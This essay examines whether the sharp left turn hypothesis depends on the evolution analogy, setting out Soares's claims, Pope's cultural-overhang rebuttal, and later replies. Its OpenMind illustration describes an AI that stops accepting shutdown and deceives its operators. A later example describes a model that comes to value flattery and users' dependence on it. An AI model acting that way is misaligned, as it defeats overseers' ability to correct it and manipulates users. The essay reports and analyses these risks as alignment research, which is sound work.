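# Does the sharp left turn depend on evolution? Replies to the cultural-overhang rebuttal

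## The sharp left turn claim and the cultural-overhang rebuttal

The sharp left turn is the hypothesis that an AI system's abilities will at some point generalize far beyond its training, while the good behavior its developers trained into it will not carry over. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, named the idea in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). If he is right, the tests developers run before the turn tell them little about how the system will behave after it.

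Much of the argument over the hypothesis has been about humans. Soares offered them as a precedent, since evolution shaped them for reproduction, but once they became clever enough they went to the Moon and invented contraception. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replied that human abilities jumped for a reason peculiar to evolution. Almost everything individuals learned in their lifetimes was lost until culture began to preserve it. AI developers don't lose what has been learned on that scale, so on Pope's account they shouldn't expect a similar jump. This reply is called the cultural-overhang rebuttal. In writing about AI, an overhang is unused potential that one small change can release all at once.

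Present-day AI systems are neural networks, which are very large collections of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the network scores better on some measure. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses a batch of examples to calculate which small change to each weight would improve the score, makes those changes, and repeats with the next batch. A language model first learns to predict large amounts of text, most of it written by people, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it further to make it useful and well behaved, for instance by having people rate its answers and adjusting the weights to make highly rated answers more likely.

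Generalization is how well something learned in training holds up in situations that training did not cover. A distribution shift is a change from situations that training covered to ones it did not. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intend. "Trained values" here means the goals and behavioral dispositions that training has given a system, whether or not the system feels or wants anything.

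### What Soares claims

Soares begins by guessing that some team will get an AI system that generalizes well enough, far outside its training, to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that the system will then more or less single-handedly threaten the world. He expects it to achieve its most impressive feats without being trained for them, just as humans landed on the Moon without many generations of selection against bad rocket engineers.

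At the same moment, he predicts, its alignment will turn out to have been shallow. He illustrates this with a fictional developer named OpenMind, which trains AI systems in many video games and simulated environments and has good luck getting them to pursue objectives that the operators describe in plain English. OpenMind trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, as a rehearsal for being switched off, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, so that they learn to keep their impact low. It also trains them on moral dilemmas, which they answer as well as they answer anything else. The team concludes that alignment was easy.

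Then one system takes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had also trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and it keeps this lesson. But it loses the lesson about accepting shutdown, and starts to avoid shutdown and to deceive its operators where deception helps. Both lessons came from the same sort of training and looked equally solid beforehand, so the hypothesis depends on some difference between them. Soares's explanation, in brief, is that accurate thinking is useful in almost any situation, whereas nothing comparable pulls a system's goals toward the ones its developers intended.

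Soares also says the turn could happen with or without recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself and gets better at doing so. Readers often mistakenly think this is required, but humans outstrip the other animals without being able to rebuild their own brains. He has in mind something closer to "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees lack.

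### Three claims in one

Soares published his post while admitting that he was not terribly happy with it, and it runs several ideas together. Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, pulled them apart into three claims:

1. **Capabilities generalize far.** An AI system performs well in many domains that nobody optimized it for, with no extra tuning for each domain.
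2. **Alignment techniques that used to work fail during the transition.** They suited earlier versions of the technology. The new version draws its ability from something new, or has reached a level so much higher that developers need a different kind of technique.
3. **Humans cannot step in.** Either the change comes too fast for them to notice, or they notice and cannot fix the alignment in time.

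The threat follows only if all three hold, and one can hold without the others. An AI might generalize to the whole of science and keep its trained values intact, which would remove this particular worry. Or the old techniques might fail slowly and in plain view, and the developers might replace them. In his post, Soares is firmest about the far generalization and the failure of alignment. He says less about why nobody could intervene, although a system that deceives its operators would obviously make intervening harder.

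Krakovna and colleagues add two optional claims to the one about capabilities. The first is that abilities in different domains all generalize at the same time, and the second is that they do so in an abrupt jump rather than gradually. Each would make the situation more dangerous, but the threat model doesn't depend on either, so the left turn need not be sharp. This matters because Pope's rebuttal applies most directly to the abrupt jump.

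They also suggest that capabilities will generalize far if the useful cognitive work starts to happen outside the training process, much as human culture developed outside genetic evolution and overtook it. For instance, an AI might write documents to itself and improve by reading them faster than SGD improves it by changing its weights. For the abrupt version, they describe an overhang in which many of a system's skills improve steadily but are held back by one missing skill. When the system acquires that skill, the others suddenly become far more effective. They used culture to argue for the sharp left turn some months before critics made it central to their rebuttal.

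### The human precedent

Natural selection makes some genes more common than others, according to how many copies of themselves they leave. A gene can leave copies by helping its carrier have offspring, or by making its carrier help relatives, who are likely to carry the same gene. Full siblings, for example, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Inclusive genetic fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes, both through its own offspring and through the relatives it helps. If we think of natural selection as a training process, inclusive genetic fitness is the score it improves.

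Yet people do not try to maximize their genetic fitness. In Soares's account, the apes from which humans descend ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their environment this served their genes. Those apes could not reason about genetic fitness, and although humans can, they have not adopted it as their goal. They enjoy food for its own sake and use condoms. Their capabilities generalized from the savanna to the Moon, but the link between behavior and reproduction, which had seemed close enough before, did not hold.

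Soares also uses the human case to support his claim about the speed of the change. He points out that the animal kingdom's airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity rise sharply once humans start to build machines. He reports having heard the reply, among others, that humans may have beaten the rest of the ecosystem by inventing culture, and that nothing that grows up inside an existing culture could do the same to humans. Soares did not argue against this reply, but remarked that failing to believe that a hard problem exists is a surefire way to avoid tackling it.

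### Pope's explanation of the jump

Less than a year later, Pope made that reply in detail. He treats evolution and individual learning as two optimization processes, one running inside the other. The outer process is natural selection on genes, which takes one step per generation. The inner process is the learning in each animal's brain, which is guided by the brain's predictions and reward circuitry and takes steps constantly.

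In an ordinary animal species, the members of a generation together take many billions of learning steps over their lives, and what they learn is lost when they die. Differences in reproductive success shift the mix of genes a little, and the next generation starts from only those genes. So nearly all the learning happens in the inner process, and nearly all of it disappears every few years.

Humans differ in that each generation passes on some of its knowledge before it dies, through teaching, imitation, language and eventually writing. Children therefore have better material to learn from than their parents had. Pope compares this to distillation, a machine learning technique in which developers use a trained model to produce training data for the next one. Some knowledge is still lost at each death, but the rest now accumulates across generations at the speed at which brains learn.

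How much faster is that? Pope offers a rough calculation. Suppose that a brain makes two updates per second, which he regards as conservative, and that a generation lasts 20 years. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so:

2 updates per second × 31.6 million seconds × 20 years ≈ 1.26 billion updates

In the time that evolution takes a single step, then, one brain takes more than a billion. Now suppose that culture manages to keep only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns:

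1.26 billion ÷ 10,000 ≈ 126,000

Pope rounds this down and concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

The numbers are guesses, but the conclusion does not depend much on them. If people passed on one part in ten million, culture would still outpace the genes more than a hundredfold, and the two would be equal only if people passed on one part in 1.26 billion. The unit of measurement is more doubtful. The calculation treats one update in one brain as equal to one generation of selection across a whole species, and it is far from obvious that the two carry similar amounts of useful information. Pope thinks the brain's update probably carries more, since the brain seems to be the stronger optimizer. He may well be right, but the essay does not show it. The figure of 100,000 is therefore best read as meaning "enormously faster".

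An obvious objection is that other animals hand things down too. Young predators watch their parents hunt. In the discussion under *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope answered that those channels are full. Each new generation of such a species receives roughly the same package as the last, which gives it a fixed head start over an animal that has only its genes. The package never grows. Human culture kept carrying more, and so what had been a constant advantage became a rising one. (Whether this is the right account of what set humans apart is a dispute of its own.)

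Pope holds that the brains of human ancestors grew more capable smoothly, as they became larger or better organized, with no sudden improvement. This growth mattered rather little while each brain's learning was lost at death. Once culture let people pass on what they learned, all that learning capacity began to matter at once. On his account the minds were much the same as before, though from outside it would look as though a new kind of mind had appeared.

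If that is correct, the human jump was the release of an overhang that evolution had created, because most learning happened in individual brains and was lost at death. Pope thinks this fully explains the jump, so he sees no reason to infer a general law that intelligence takes off past some level.

### What it would take to repeat it

Pope argues that if we understand the mechanism behind the human jump, and that mechanism does not apply to AI development, then forecasts about AI should not use evolution at all, even as an illustration. He claims that what happened to humans gives no reason to expect AI to take a sharp left turn, not that AI will never take one.

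To show that the mechanism does not apply, he lists what an AI developer would have to do to get a sharp left turn for the same reasons that evolution got one:

1. Deliberately create an inner optimizer, and a very obvious one, whose own training objective makes no mention of human values.
2. Give this inner optimizer billions of times more optimization power than the outer process that created it.
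3. Let it run freely, with no supervision, limits or interventions from the outer process.

Each item describes evolution and brains. The brain is the inner optimizer. Its objective is to predict its senses well and obtain rewards such as food and sex, and doesn't include inclusive genetic fitness. The billions are brain updates per generation. Evolution doesn't correct an animal during its life when it starts to learn the wrong thing, and selects only through which animals reproduce. A developer who trains a network with SGD, by contrast, can check and adjust it as often as they like.

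Pope illustrates this with an analogy about cars. Some engineers want to build a very reliable car, and someone warns them that their designs will tend to explode as they become more powerful. None of their prototypes has ever exploded. The warning is based on an earlier manufacturer, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes did. The engineers discover that EVO-Inc. was run by insane space clowns who had fitted the cars with armed landmines instead of hubcaps. Pope says the engineers can learn approximately nothing from this. Their own cars may catch fire for another reason, such as a badly designed fuel tank, but in that case they should study fuel tanks. Someone who generalized from EVO-Inc.'s crash data might put armor between the driver and the wheels and leave the fuel tank unchanged.

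Pope's essay won first prize in a contest on AI worldviews held by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which prompted a long rejoinder. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that all three conditions are stricter than they need to be. It says that an inner optimizer created by accident would do the same things as one created deliberately. The inner process only has to be better at whatever matters, not billions of times more powerful, and the outer process only has to be too weak to keep control, not completely absent. The rejoinder also objects to the car analogy, arguing that if the firm with the landmines had dominated the market and built the best cars in the world, that would be an important fact about car firms.

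Pope lists what it would take for a sharp left turn to arise from the same mechanism as the human one. The criticism of these conditions would be fair if they were requirements for any sharp left turn. His narrower claim is defensible, but it only rules out AI development repeating human history. It leaves open whether something else could produce a similar result.

Developers now train models to work through hard problems in very long chains of written reasoning before they answer, which comes closer to the conditions than anything Pope described in 2023. A later commenter on Pope's essay asked whether this wasn't pretty much an inner process with a great deal of freedom. Another replied that training can adjust a model step by step in response to the content of its reasoning, while natural selection has no access to what an animal saw or thought. The second commenter also pointed out that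 a model starts each chain of reasoning with everything it has learned from human text, including a good deal about human values, rather than as a blank slate. Both differences are real, although the same commenter expected developers to move toward forms of reasoning that people cannot read, which would weaken the first.

### Why the gain would come only once

Besides the argument about what AI developers do not do, the rebuttal includes a positive claim, the one-time harvest, that AI has already had its version of the cultural jump and will not have another.

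Part of the rebuttal concerns computing power. A lab that worked as evolution does would split its computing budget over millions of tiny models, train each from scratch, delete them all, and keep only a slightly better recipe for the next batch. Such a lab would have a huge untapped reserve, and its progress would leap as soon as it stopped deleting its models. Pope says real labs do nearly the opposite. They use small models to settle the recipe, then put most of the budget into one large training run and keep the resulting model. OpenAI predicted some aspects of the performance of GPT-4, its leading model when Pope wrote, from models that used between 1,000 and 10,000 times less computing power. Pope doubts that all the tuning combined used as much computing power as the final run.

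Researchers have tried two-level training on purpose, and he takes their results as a further sign that the reserve is missing. One method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, prepares a network to adapt quickly to new tasks. It used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer one, which is far below a ratio of a billion. Later work reached about the same performance with almost all of that inner computation removed.

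Developers still train each new leading model from scratch and throw away the computation that went into its predecessors, which is a little like losing a person's knowledge when they die. Pope answers that each generation of models uses several times more computing power than the one before, so all the earlier generations together add little. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, the earlier models together used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or one ninth as much as the new model. If the factor is three, they used half as much. Reusing all of that computation would therefore gain a lab roughly 11 to 50 percent, whereas culture gave humans a factor of 100,000.

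The end of a conversation is a closer match for death. A language model learns much from the text in front of it without any change to its weights, and it loses this when the conversation ends. According to one reader's summary in the discussion under the essay, even if developers found a way to save all of it, that would not give models a learning process stronger than SGD, because training uses vastly more computing power than this kind of learning does. The comparison held for the models of 2023, but it depends on how labs divide their computing power between training a model and running it, which could change.

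The rest of the harvest argument concerns knowledge. Human culture took thousands of years to accumulate, but pretraining gives a model an enormous written sample of it at once, so the model skips the stage at which each learner starts with nothing. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, sums up this side of Pope's case in terms of bandwidth. Humans pass ideas to one another at a high rate, other animals do so at a far lower one, and language models belong with the humans. On this account, human abilities jumped when humans moved from the low rate to the high one, and language models have the high rate from the start.

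Developers can get the large gain from training on accumulated human knowledge only once. The next model will train on much the same text, plus whatever people have written since. It may learn more from that text, but there is no second human record to train on. *Is there a culture overhang* bases a forecast on this. It argues that the ideas that survive in a culture are ones people find easy to learn, pass on and recombine. If AI learns in a broadly similar way, it will find them easy too, and will quickly reach the limits of human knowledge and make the easy discoveries just beyond them. After that, it would have more trouble making progress.

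Pope's argument does not depend on that forecast of a slowdown. The absence of a second library rules out a second gain of the same kind, but an AI might still add to the library quickly by its own efforts. Pope himself allows that progress could become very fast if AIs do AI research or gather their own new training data, though he expects a smaller jump than the human one and expects alignment techniques mostly to survive it. He also attributes the breadth of human ability to the same source as its rapid growth. People became competent in so many fields because science and culture kept widening the material they learned from, so he argues that an AI should not suddenly become general without a matching extension of its training data.

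Defenders of the sharp left turn reply that the hypothesis never depended on culture or any other particular source of ability. One of them wrote in the discussion under Pope's essay that it concerns what happens once an AI reaches human-level capability or beyond, whatever method got it there. On this version, general reasoning will lead a system into situations where its trained values no longer hold, whether that reasoning came from evolution, pretraining on human text or a method nobody has tried yet.

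## What evolution was cited for in the original argument

Defenders who say the sharp left turn never depended on evolution are making a claim about what its proponents wrote. The claim holds up better for the prediction that trained values will fail, because Soares gave reasons for it that don't involve humans at all. For the prediction that abilities will jump suddenly, he offered little except the human case.

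### Evidence, possibility and illustration

People cite a past case for different purposes, and an objection that defeats one use may leave the others alone.

A single case can be evidence for a general tendency. If humans advanced rapidly for reasons that apply to any powerful learning process, their history makes it more likely that an AI will do so too. That evidence weakens if someone finds a cause specific to humans. Suppose the water from one village well makes people ill, and a neighbor starts to worry about every well in the district. If someone then pulls a dead sheep out of that well, the illness is no longer much of a reason to worry about the others. Pope claims to have found a similarly local explanation for the human case.

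A single case can also prove that something is possible, and learning how it came about doesn't undo the proof. Humans look like a counterexample to the claim that a process which selects minds for X always produces minds that want X, whatever culture contributed. But this proves little about SGD, under which the same outcome may be rare or impossible. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a written dialogue, opens with roughly this kind of argument, that alignment doesn't happen by default because, in the one known case of a process creating general intelligence, the result did not share the target of the process. One failure refutes "always", but "by default" sounds more like "usually", so even this modest version treats humans as some evidence of a tendency.

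A case can also serve only as an illustration. It helps readers picture a mechanism that they can then look for in AI directly, and if the history turns out to be wrong, another example can replace it. Pope objects to this use as well, because a bad illustration leads people to look for the wrong danger.

### What Soares wrote in 2022

Soares calls the human relation to genetic fitness his "central analogy" for the failure of alignment. Humans were shaped by selection for genetic fitness, but they kept their old motives even after they became able to understand it. In a footnote, Soares adds that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but feel no urge to rewire themselves to enjoy a meal only to the extent that it helps them reproduce.

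In another footnote, he uses animals to explain why good answers to moral questions don't reassure him. Chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he sees that as no reason to think an enhanced chimpanzee would be more likely than an enhanced squirrel to remove its own hunger once it understood fitness. This is only an illustration, since nobody has enhanced either animal.

When Soares explains why values should fail to carry over, he mostly doesn't rely on the central analogy to evolution. He argues that accurate thinking is useful almost everywhere, while nothing comparable keeps a system's goals from drifting. He also argues that a capable system will have reasons to avoid shutdown, whatever its goals. Both claims could be true or false of a neural network even if humans had never evolved.

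The human case matters much more when Soares turns to speed. He imagines a critic who expects that before a small team has an AI able to overpower everyone, a larger body such as a state will have a slightly weaker one that can hold it in check. He answers that humans, "the one real example of intelligence being developed", put a sharp bend in the animal kingdom's records. He has heard replies to this, including one about culture, but he doesn't argue against them and says that he is summarizing his view of the turn, not arguing for it. The human case is evidence here, so the cultural explanation, which Pope went on to argue for, bears on it directly.

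Soares gives one other reason to expect a turn, which is that many different paths lead to good thinking. He says this is why natural selection could reach general intelligence without foresight. Pope thinks the human jump doesn't require a general cause of this kind. Soares's argument supports the idea that a system will become general if developers push it far enough, but it doesn't establish whether this will happen faster than rivals can follow.

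Soares's confidence doesn't seem to come mainly from the analogy with evolution. In the post, he names things that could change his mind, such as a technical understanding of intelligence, or AI systems that pass certain levels of ability without any turn. A discovery about human prehistory isn't on the list. He also concedes that human developers have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can see the problem coming and adjust their training. Still, a reader in 2022 who wanted an observed case rather than a theoretical reason would have found little besides humans.

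### The analogy in later and neighboring texts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relied more on human history in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He argued that humans fell out of alignment with reproduction when a burst of technology, including contraception, arrived too fast for natural selection to respond. This happened some time after the start of farming, which he places about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year takeoff. People had also begun to reflect on themselves more, he wrote, and cultural evolution had begun to program them more, so many of the things that had tied their behavior to reproduction stopped working at about the same time.

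Culture is already part of this story. If Pope is right that culture caused the jump in human abilities, it could also have broken the link to fitness, so the two accounts are compatible.

By October 2023, when *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* appeared, the analogy had shrunk to a parenthesis. Soares argues there that a dangerously capable AI will behave as if it cares about outcomes, because people are trying to build systems that can bring about narrow results such as a cancer cure. He expects it to care about a set of odd correlates of its training signal. In the parenthesis, he compares this to natural selection, which favors genes for fitness but produced people who like ice cream when it is frozen and not when it has melted. The example looks like an illustration, and the argument would have the same structure without it, but it is the only support he offers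 at that point for the claim about odd correlates.

Several readers were tired of the evolution analogy. One objected that evolution sets the conditions under which minds learn but doesn't grow the minds themselves, and that people come to like ice cream because they eat some and find it rewarding. Another commenter separated two arguments that people often conflate. The first, the argument from direct implication, is that humans are misaligned with evolution and therefore AIs will be misaligned with their training objectives. The commenter found this argument weak. The second uses evolution as an intuition pump. Thinking about the human case helps people notice features of AI training that could produce unwanted goals, and they can then forget evolution and study the AI. The commenter guessed that Soares and most others meant the second.

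A third participant answered that even an intuition pump must draw on a process with a similar enough causal structure, or people will pick whichever comparison suits them. That seems too strict for a comparison one intends to discard. If the human story leads a researcher to a real feature of AI training, the researcher loses nothing by having started from a poor analogy. The objection is fair against anyone who relies on the story without going on to look for such a feature.

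The story became prominent again in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares's book for general readers. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* identifies the comparison with natural selection as the primary argument of the book's fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For". This prominence may overstate how much Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the comparison, since a popular book needs a vivid example. But it would be odd to tell a reader who learned the case from that chapter that evolution was never important to it.

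Zack M. Davis had already satirized the habit of citing evolution in his dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024). A pessimist called Doomimir promises empirical evidence and then brings up human evolution, disappointing Simplicia, the optimist, who had hoped for evidence about AI. Doomimir insists that humans are "our only example" of an outer optimization process producing a general intelligence. He says they show that training a mind on a reward needn't produce a mind that pursues the reward. Simplicia agrees at once, which infuriates him. She takes the human case to prove that such failures are possible, but still thinks people can learn which kinds of training produce which goals.

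### Whether humans did abandon fitness

All of this assumes that humans departed from what natural selection favored. Soares found that people resisted this idea, and in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) he separated a weaker claim from a stronger one. He hoped everyone could accept the weaker claim, that humans don't literally optimize for genetic fitness and regularly trade it away for other things. He recognized that people could dispute the stronger claim, that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

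Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, instead judges the outcome by how many copies of their genes humans have left. There are more than eight billion humans and perhaps a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. By this standard, the arrival of general intelligence has gone very well, and Cannell warns against any definition of peak fitness that leaves out "the species currently smiling from on top a giant heap of utility".

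He and Soares can both be right, since he is counting descendants and Soares is talking about motives. An AI might similarly serve its developers well for a long time without caring about what they intend. Davis's pessimist says the real break is still to come, because people who could move their minds onto computers would have no reason to keep their DNA. That may be true, but then the disaster in the analogy is partly a forecast about humans, so it can't serve as the observed case that supports a forecast about AI.

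Kaj Sotala questions the premise for a different reason. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favors a trait, and that the traits it favors keep changing. He imagines a breeder who likes pale moths and lets them reproduce more often than dark ones. In his example, the gene variant for paleness leaves 45 copies for each one in the parents' generation, and the variant for darkness leaves 32.5. The breeder wanted pale moths, and the fitness figures measure how strongly the breeder favored them, so it would be strange to say that the breeder was optimizing for fitness.

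On this view, selection gave humans a mixture of desires, for sex, children, food and safety, which they still have. Contraception is new, but people have always limited their families, sometimes by infanticide or neglect. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, tend to have fewer children than farmers, for whom they are an asset. Sotala concludes that an AI trained steadily for one goal might retain it more firmly than humans retained any one of their desires. One critic replied that targets often shift in AI training too. A program that learns Go by playing against other programs may pick up a tactic that beats weak opponents but later stops working.

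Pope also discounts the human case for a reason separate from his account of the jump. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he points out that a person born today learns from scratch in today's environment, and that nobody trained humans on the savanna and then moved the same humans into a city. Ancestral and modern people are therefore two training runs on different data, and the difference in their behavior doesn't show how one trained system would act in a new setting. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote the long rejoinder to Pope's essay, was not reassured, because AI developers also keep training new systems, on new data and with new methods. This worry baffled Pope, who asked where else a system's alignment could come from, if not from how its developers trained it.

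His point seems right but limited. It implies that humans are a poor model of a finished AI facing a distribution shift, but they remain a better model of what may happen when developers use an old training recipe on new data without checking what it now produces.

### Breeders and slack

Some writers have tried to repair the analogy. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares developers to breeders, who control the environments their animals grow up in, much as developers choose the text a model learns from. Davis's Simplicia also likes this comparison. She would expect loyal dogs bred for intelligence to stay roughly loyal as they became smarter than us.

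Doomimir offers two breeding experiments as counterexamples. Experimenters who selected insects for small populations hoped for restrained breeding but got insects that ate one another's larvae. Choosing the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced bullies that made their neighbors lay fewer. Simplicia answers that these surprises came from people who hadn't thought hard about what they were selecting for. Developers can also give far more detailed guidance than natural selection, which depends only on who left descendants. A network has to match billions of examples, which leaves much less room for strange solutions. The hens are still a useful warning, because the breeder got exactly the trait that the test measured.

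*A lens on the sharp left turn* (2025) tries to state the concern without referring to animals. It defines optimization slack as how much an inner learning process can do before the outer process corrects it. Slack comes partly from delay and partly from information that the outer process never receives. In Soares's account of evolution, the slack is immense because a person can learn for decades while natural selection responds only through births and deaths. A network whose weights SGD adjusts after every batch has little slack. An AI agent that worked for weeks between updates, keeping notes for itself, would have more. One could try to estimate the slack in an actual system without settling whether the system resembles a primate.

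### Which claim Pope answered

Defenders have accused Pope of refuting a version of the sharp left turn that Soares never held. A commenter called Max H made this case in September 2023 under Jason Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. He thought Pope's essay was a decent argument that systems built with current methods would not take a sharp left turn. But he wrote that the hypothesis is about systems at or above the human level, which those methods had not produced. He argued that showing how current training differs from evolution would settle the question only for someone who already believed that trends below the human level will continue above it, which the hypothesis denies.

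Pope said he found this confusing. He replied that the whole essay was about rapid gains from sources other than SGD, and that its second half examines two of them, AI doing AI research and AI gathering its own training data. Both would probably involve AI at or above the human level, and he had argued that both were manageable. Max H answered that it doesn't matter how steep the gains are or which method produces them. He thought human-level systems are special because they can reflect on themselves and deceive, so even a small, gradual step into that range could be enough. He called Pope's target a strawman and told readers to look again at Soares's footnotes.

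The footnotes support Max H on one point, since Soares doesn't tie the dangerous generality he describes there to a method or a particular rate of progress. But in the main text, Soares cites the sharp bend in the human case as a reason to doubt that rivals will keep up, which supports Pope. Pope answered an argument that Soares had made, while Max H was defending a different argument in the post that doesn't depend on the bend.

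### A history that did not happen

Mowshowitz thought Pope went too far in calling the human case no evidence at all. He considered a hypothetical history in which human civilization took millions of years to reach its present state, with slow and steady gains, and people consciously devoted themselves to genetic fitness. He argued that it would be crazy not to become less worried about AI on learning that this had happened, so what actually happened must be reason for at least some worry.

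Pope replied that the imagined world is close to impossible. If it existed, it would contradict nearly all his models of how optimizing processes gain abilities, and he would need new ones before he could say what to expect of AI. Given how evolution works, he thinks a sharp jump was bound to come once people could pass on what they learned, whether or not there is a general law of sharp jumps, so the jump isn't evidence for or against such a law.

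He also explained why the lesson from evolution doesn't apply to AI even where the two share causes. One such cause is that a stronger optimizer running for more steps makes more progress. In AI development, this predicts that the present trend will continue as developers add computing power. In human history, it predicts an explosion, because culture suddenly put to use something like a billion times more optimization. Another is that learners do what their training rewards. That sounds fairly benign in AI, but in evolution it predicts that modern people will behave quite unlike their ancestors, because they learn in a different world. Someone could use both principles to explain everything that happened to humans and still expect AI development to go smoothly.

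Mowshowitz expected a difference in structure to weaken the inference but seldom to cancel it, since most useful comparisons are between things that differ in some of their causes. But he granted that if the human path was overdetermined, there is no reason to cite it, and people should talk about the mechanisms instead. He suspected that people cite evolution because the mechanisms are far from obvious to most people until they have seen the result.

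### An example with invented numbers

The disagreement is over one quantity, and a calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much depends on it. Let G be the hypothesis that general causes, present in both AI training and evolution, produce sharp left turns. Suppose someone gives G a probability of 0.3 before considering human history, and that the human jump was certain if G is true.

What remains is the probability of the human jump if G is false. Say that it is 0.1, so that without general causes a jump like ours would have been a fluke. Bayes' rule then gives:

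P(G | jump) = (0.3 × 1) ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.30 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 0.81

On these numbers the human case is powerful evidence. Now suppose Pope is right, and the way evolution works made the jump certain even if G is false:

P(G | jump) = (0.3 × 1) ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.30

The probability ends where it began.

Both men reason correctly from their own estimates, and Mowshowitz's test gives the matching result in each case. If the figure is 0.1, a history without a jump had a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and would have ruled G out, so the real history counts in G's favor. If the figure is 1, a history without a jump was impossible, so we learn nothing by asking what it would have shown.

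Jan Kulveit thinks we don't understand what happened with culture well enough to be confident in Pope's account. Animals pass things to their young through many channels besides genes, including imitation, symbiotic microbes, conditions in the womb, and built surroundings such as beaver dams. He points to mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another perform the same action, and which make up about a tenth of the neurons in some areas of its cortex. This seems to him like a large capacity for copying parents. If that capacity was there all along, it is suspicious that so large a gain was still available from widening the channel between generations.

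Kulveit suggests instead that culture was a new search process. Once ideas could spread from brain to brain faster than they died out, they began to evolve on their own, which led to the discovery of fire, symbolic language and trade. Something quite specific might have triggered this. He imagines a fantasy world in which anyone who repeats a certain string of 128 bits can cast a spell. Creatures there could be very capable of passing on knowledge and still lack the string, and their progress would jump when one of them found it. We can't rule out that our own history was a bit like that, or that AI development will be.

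Pope's point that what other animals hand down never grows is a good answer to the beavers. It doesn't settle whether widening the channel or starting a new search made the difference, and Kulveit's search looks more like something that could happen again. (He is skeptical of strong conclusions from human evolution in general, including ones about sudden jumps.)

Suppose, then, that someone is 70 percent confident in Pope's explanation, on which the jump was certain anyway, and otherwise goes back to the figure of 0.1. The probability of the jump without general causes becomes 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73, and:

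P(G | jump) = 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.7 × 0.73) = 0.30 ÷ 0.811 ≈ 0.37

So Kulveit's doubts restore a little of the evidence from human history. Even someone who accepts the cultural explanation but is fairly unsure of it should update only slightly on that evidence, far less than the rise to 0.81.

### Where the starting probability comes from

In this example, no explanation of the human jump, however good, can bring G below 0.30. Explaining evidence away removes the support it gave, and the claim returns to the probability it had on other grounds. Similarly, in the village well example, the dead sheep doesn't show that the other wells are clean. To refute the claim, Pope would need an observation that is more likely if the claim is false than if it is true.

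This helps defenders little if the other grounds are weak. Pope asks why, without the evolutionary analogy, anyone should give serious weight to the very specific idea that AIs will suddenly become general at the same time as all our alignment techniques fail. That idea requires two surprising things to happen together. If they were unrelated and each had a one in three chance, the chance of both would be one in nine. Defenders say the two are related because the same growth in reasoning causes both, but they then have to make that connection plausible without relying on the example of humans.

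Readers also risk counting the same evidence twice. Someone who has spent years hearing about apes and condoms may report a starting probability of 0.3 that already reflects the evidence from apes. If Pope convinces them, they should end up below 0.3.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that researchers no longer need comparisons as remote as evolution. Broad analogies may have reasonably informed a best guess in 2005, but researchers can now observe how trained systems behave on unfamiliar inputs, and even poor evidence of that kind is better than evolution. A commenter under the same post replied that the real argument was always abstract and makes no reference to evolution. According to the commenter, optimizing a large and complicated system until it scores well doesn't reveal how it achieves the score, so no one can infer with much confidence what it will do in situations unlike its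 training. The commenter treated humans as one piece of evidence for this argument, perhaps the central one, rather than as the argument itself.

That makes the concern independent of evolution, but also weaker. Not knowing how a system gets its score is as much a reason to be unsure whether its abilities will last as whether its good behavior will. Soares predicts that the abilities will carry over and the values will not, so he needs to identify a difference between the two that would explain this.

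## Why competence is expected to generalize further than trained values

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system with a false belief can learn from its mistakes, because its predictions fail and its plans go badly. A system with a goal that its developers never intended may still predict and plan perfectly well, so it will see no sign that anything is wrong.

### Correction from the world

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that questions about what the world is like, or which actions lead to which results, have nearly a single set of right answers, and that even a simple training process pushes a system toward them. When the system believes something false, "reality hits back" at its predictions. A fault in how it forms beliefs causes errors on many different tasks, and SGD can reduce them all by fixing that fault. But a wrong goal may earn good scores on every case that training covers, which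 leaves SGD no errors to reduce, however terrible the goal would be elsewhere. Yudkowsky adds that a system could think hard about its goals and remain content with any of a great many different ones.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a post from the AI company Goodfire, gives two examples of what a model might learn in training. In the first, a quirk in the data teaches the model that the answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with a 2. When it later uses a logarithm to work out how a suspension bridge will behave in a storm, the results make no sense, so it traces the error and stops relying on the habit. In the second, developers try to teach the same model to be nice, but their raters also reward flattery, and the model comes to value both niceness and making people dependent on it. The model may well notice the desire for dependence, but no failed calculation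 would show it that the desire is wrong, and whether it regards the desire as a flaw depends on what it already values.

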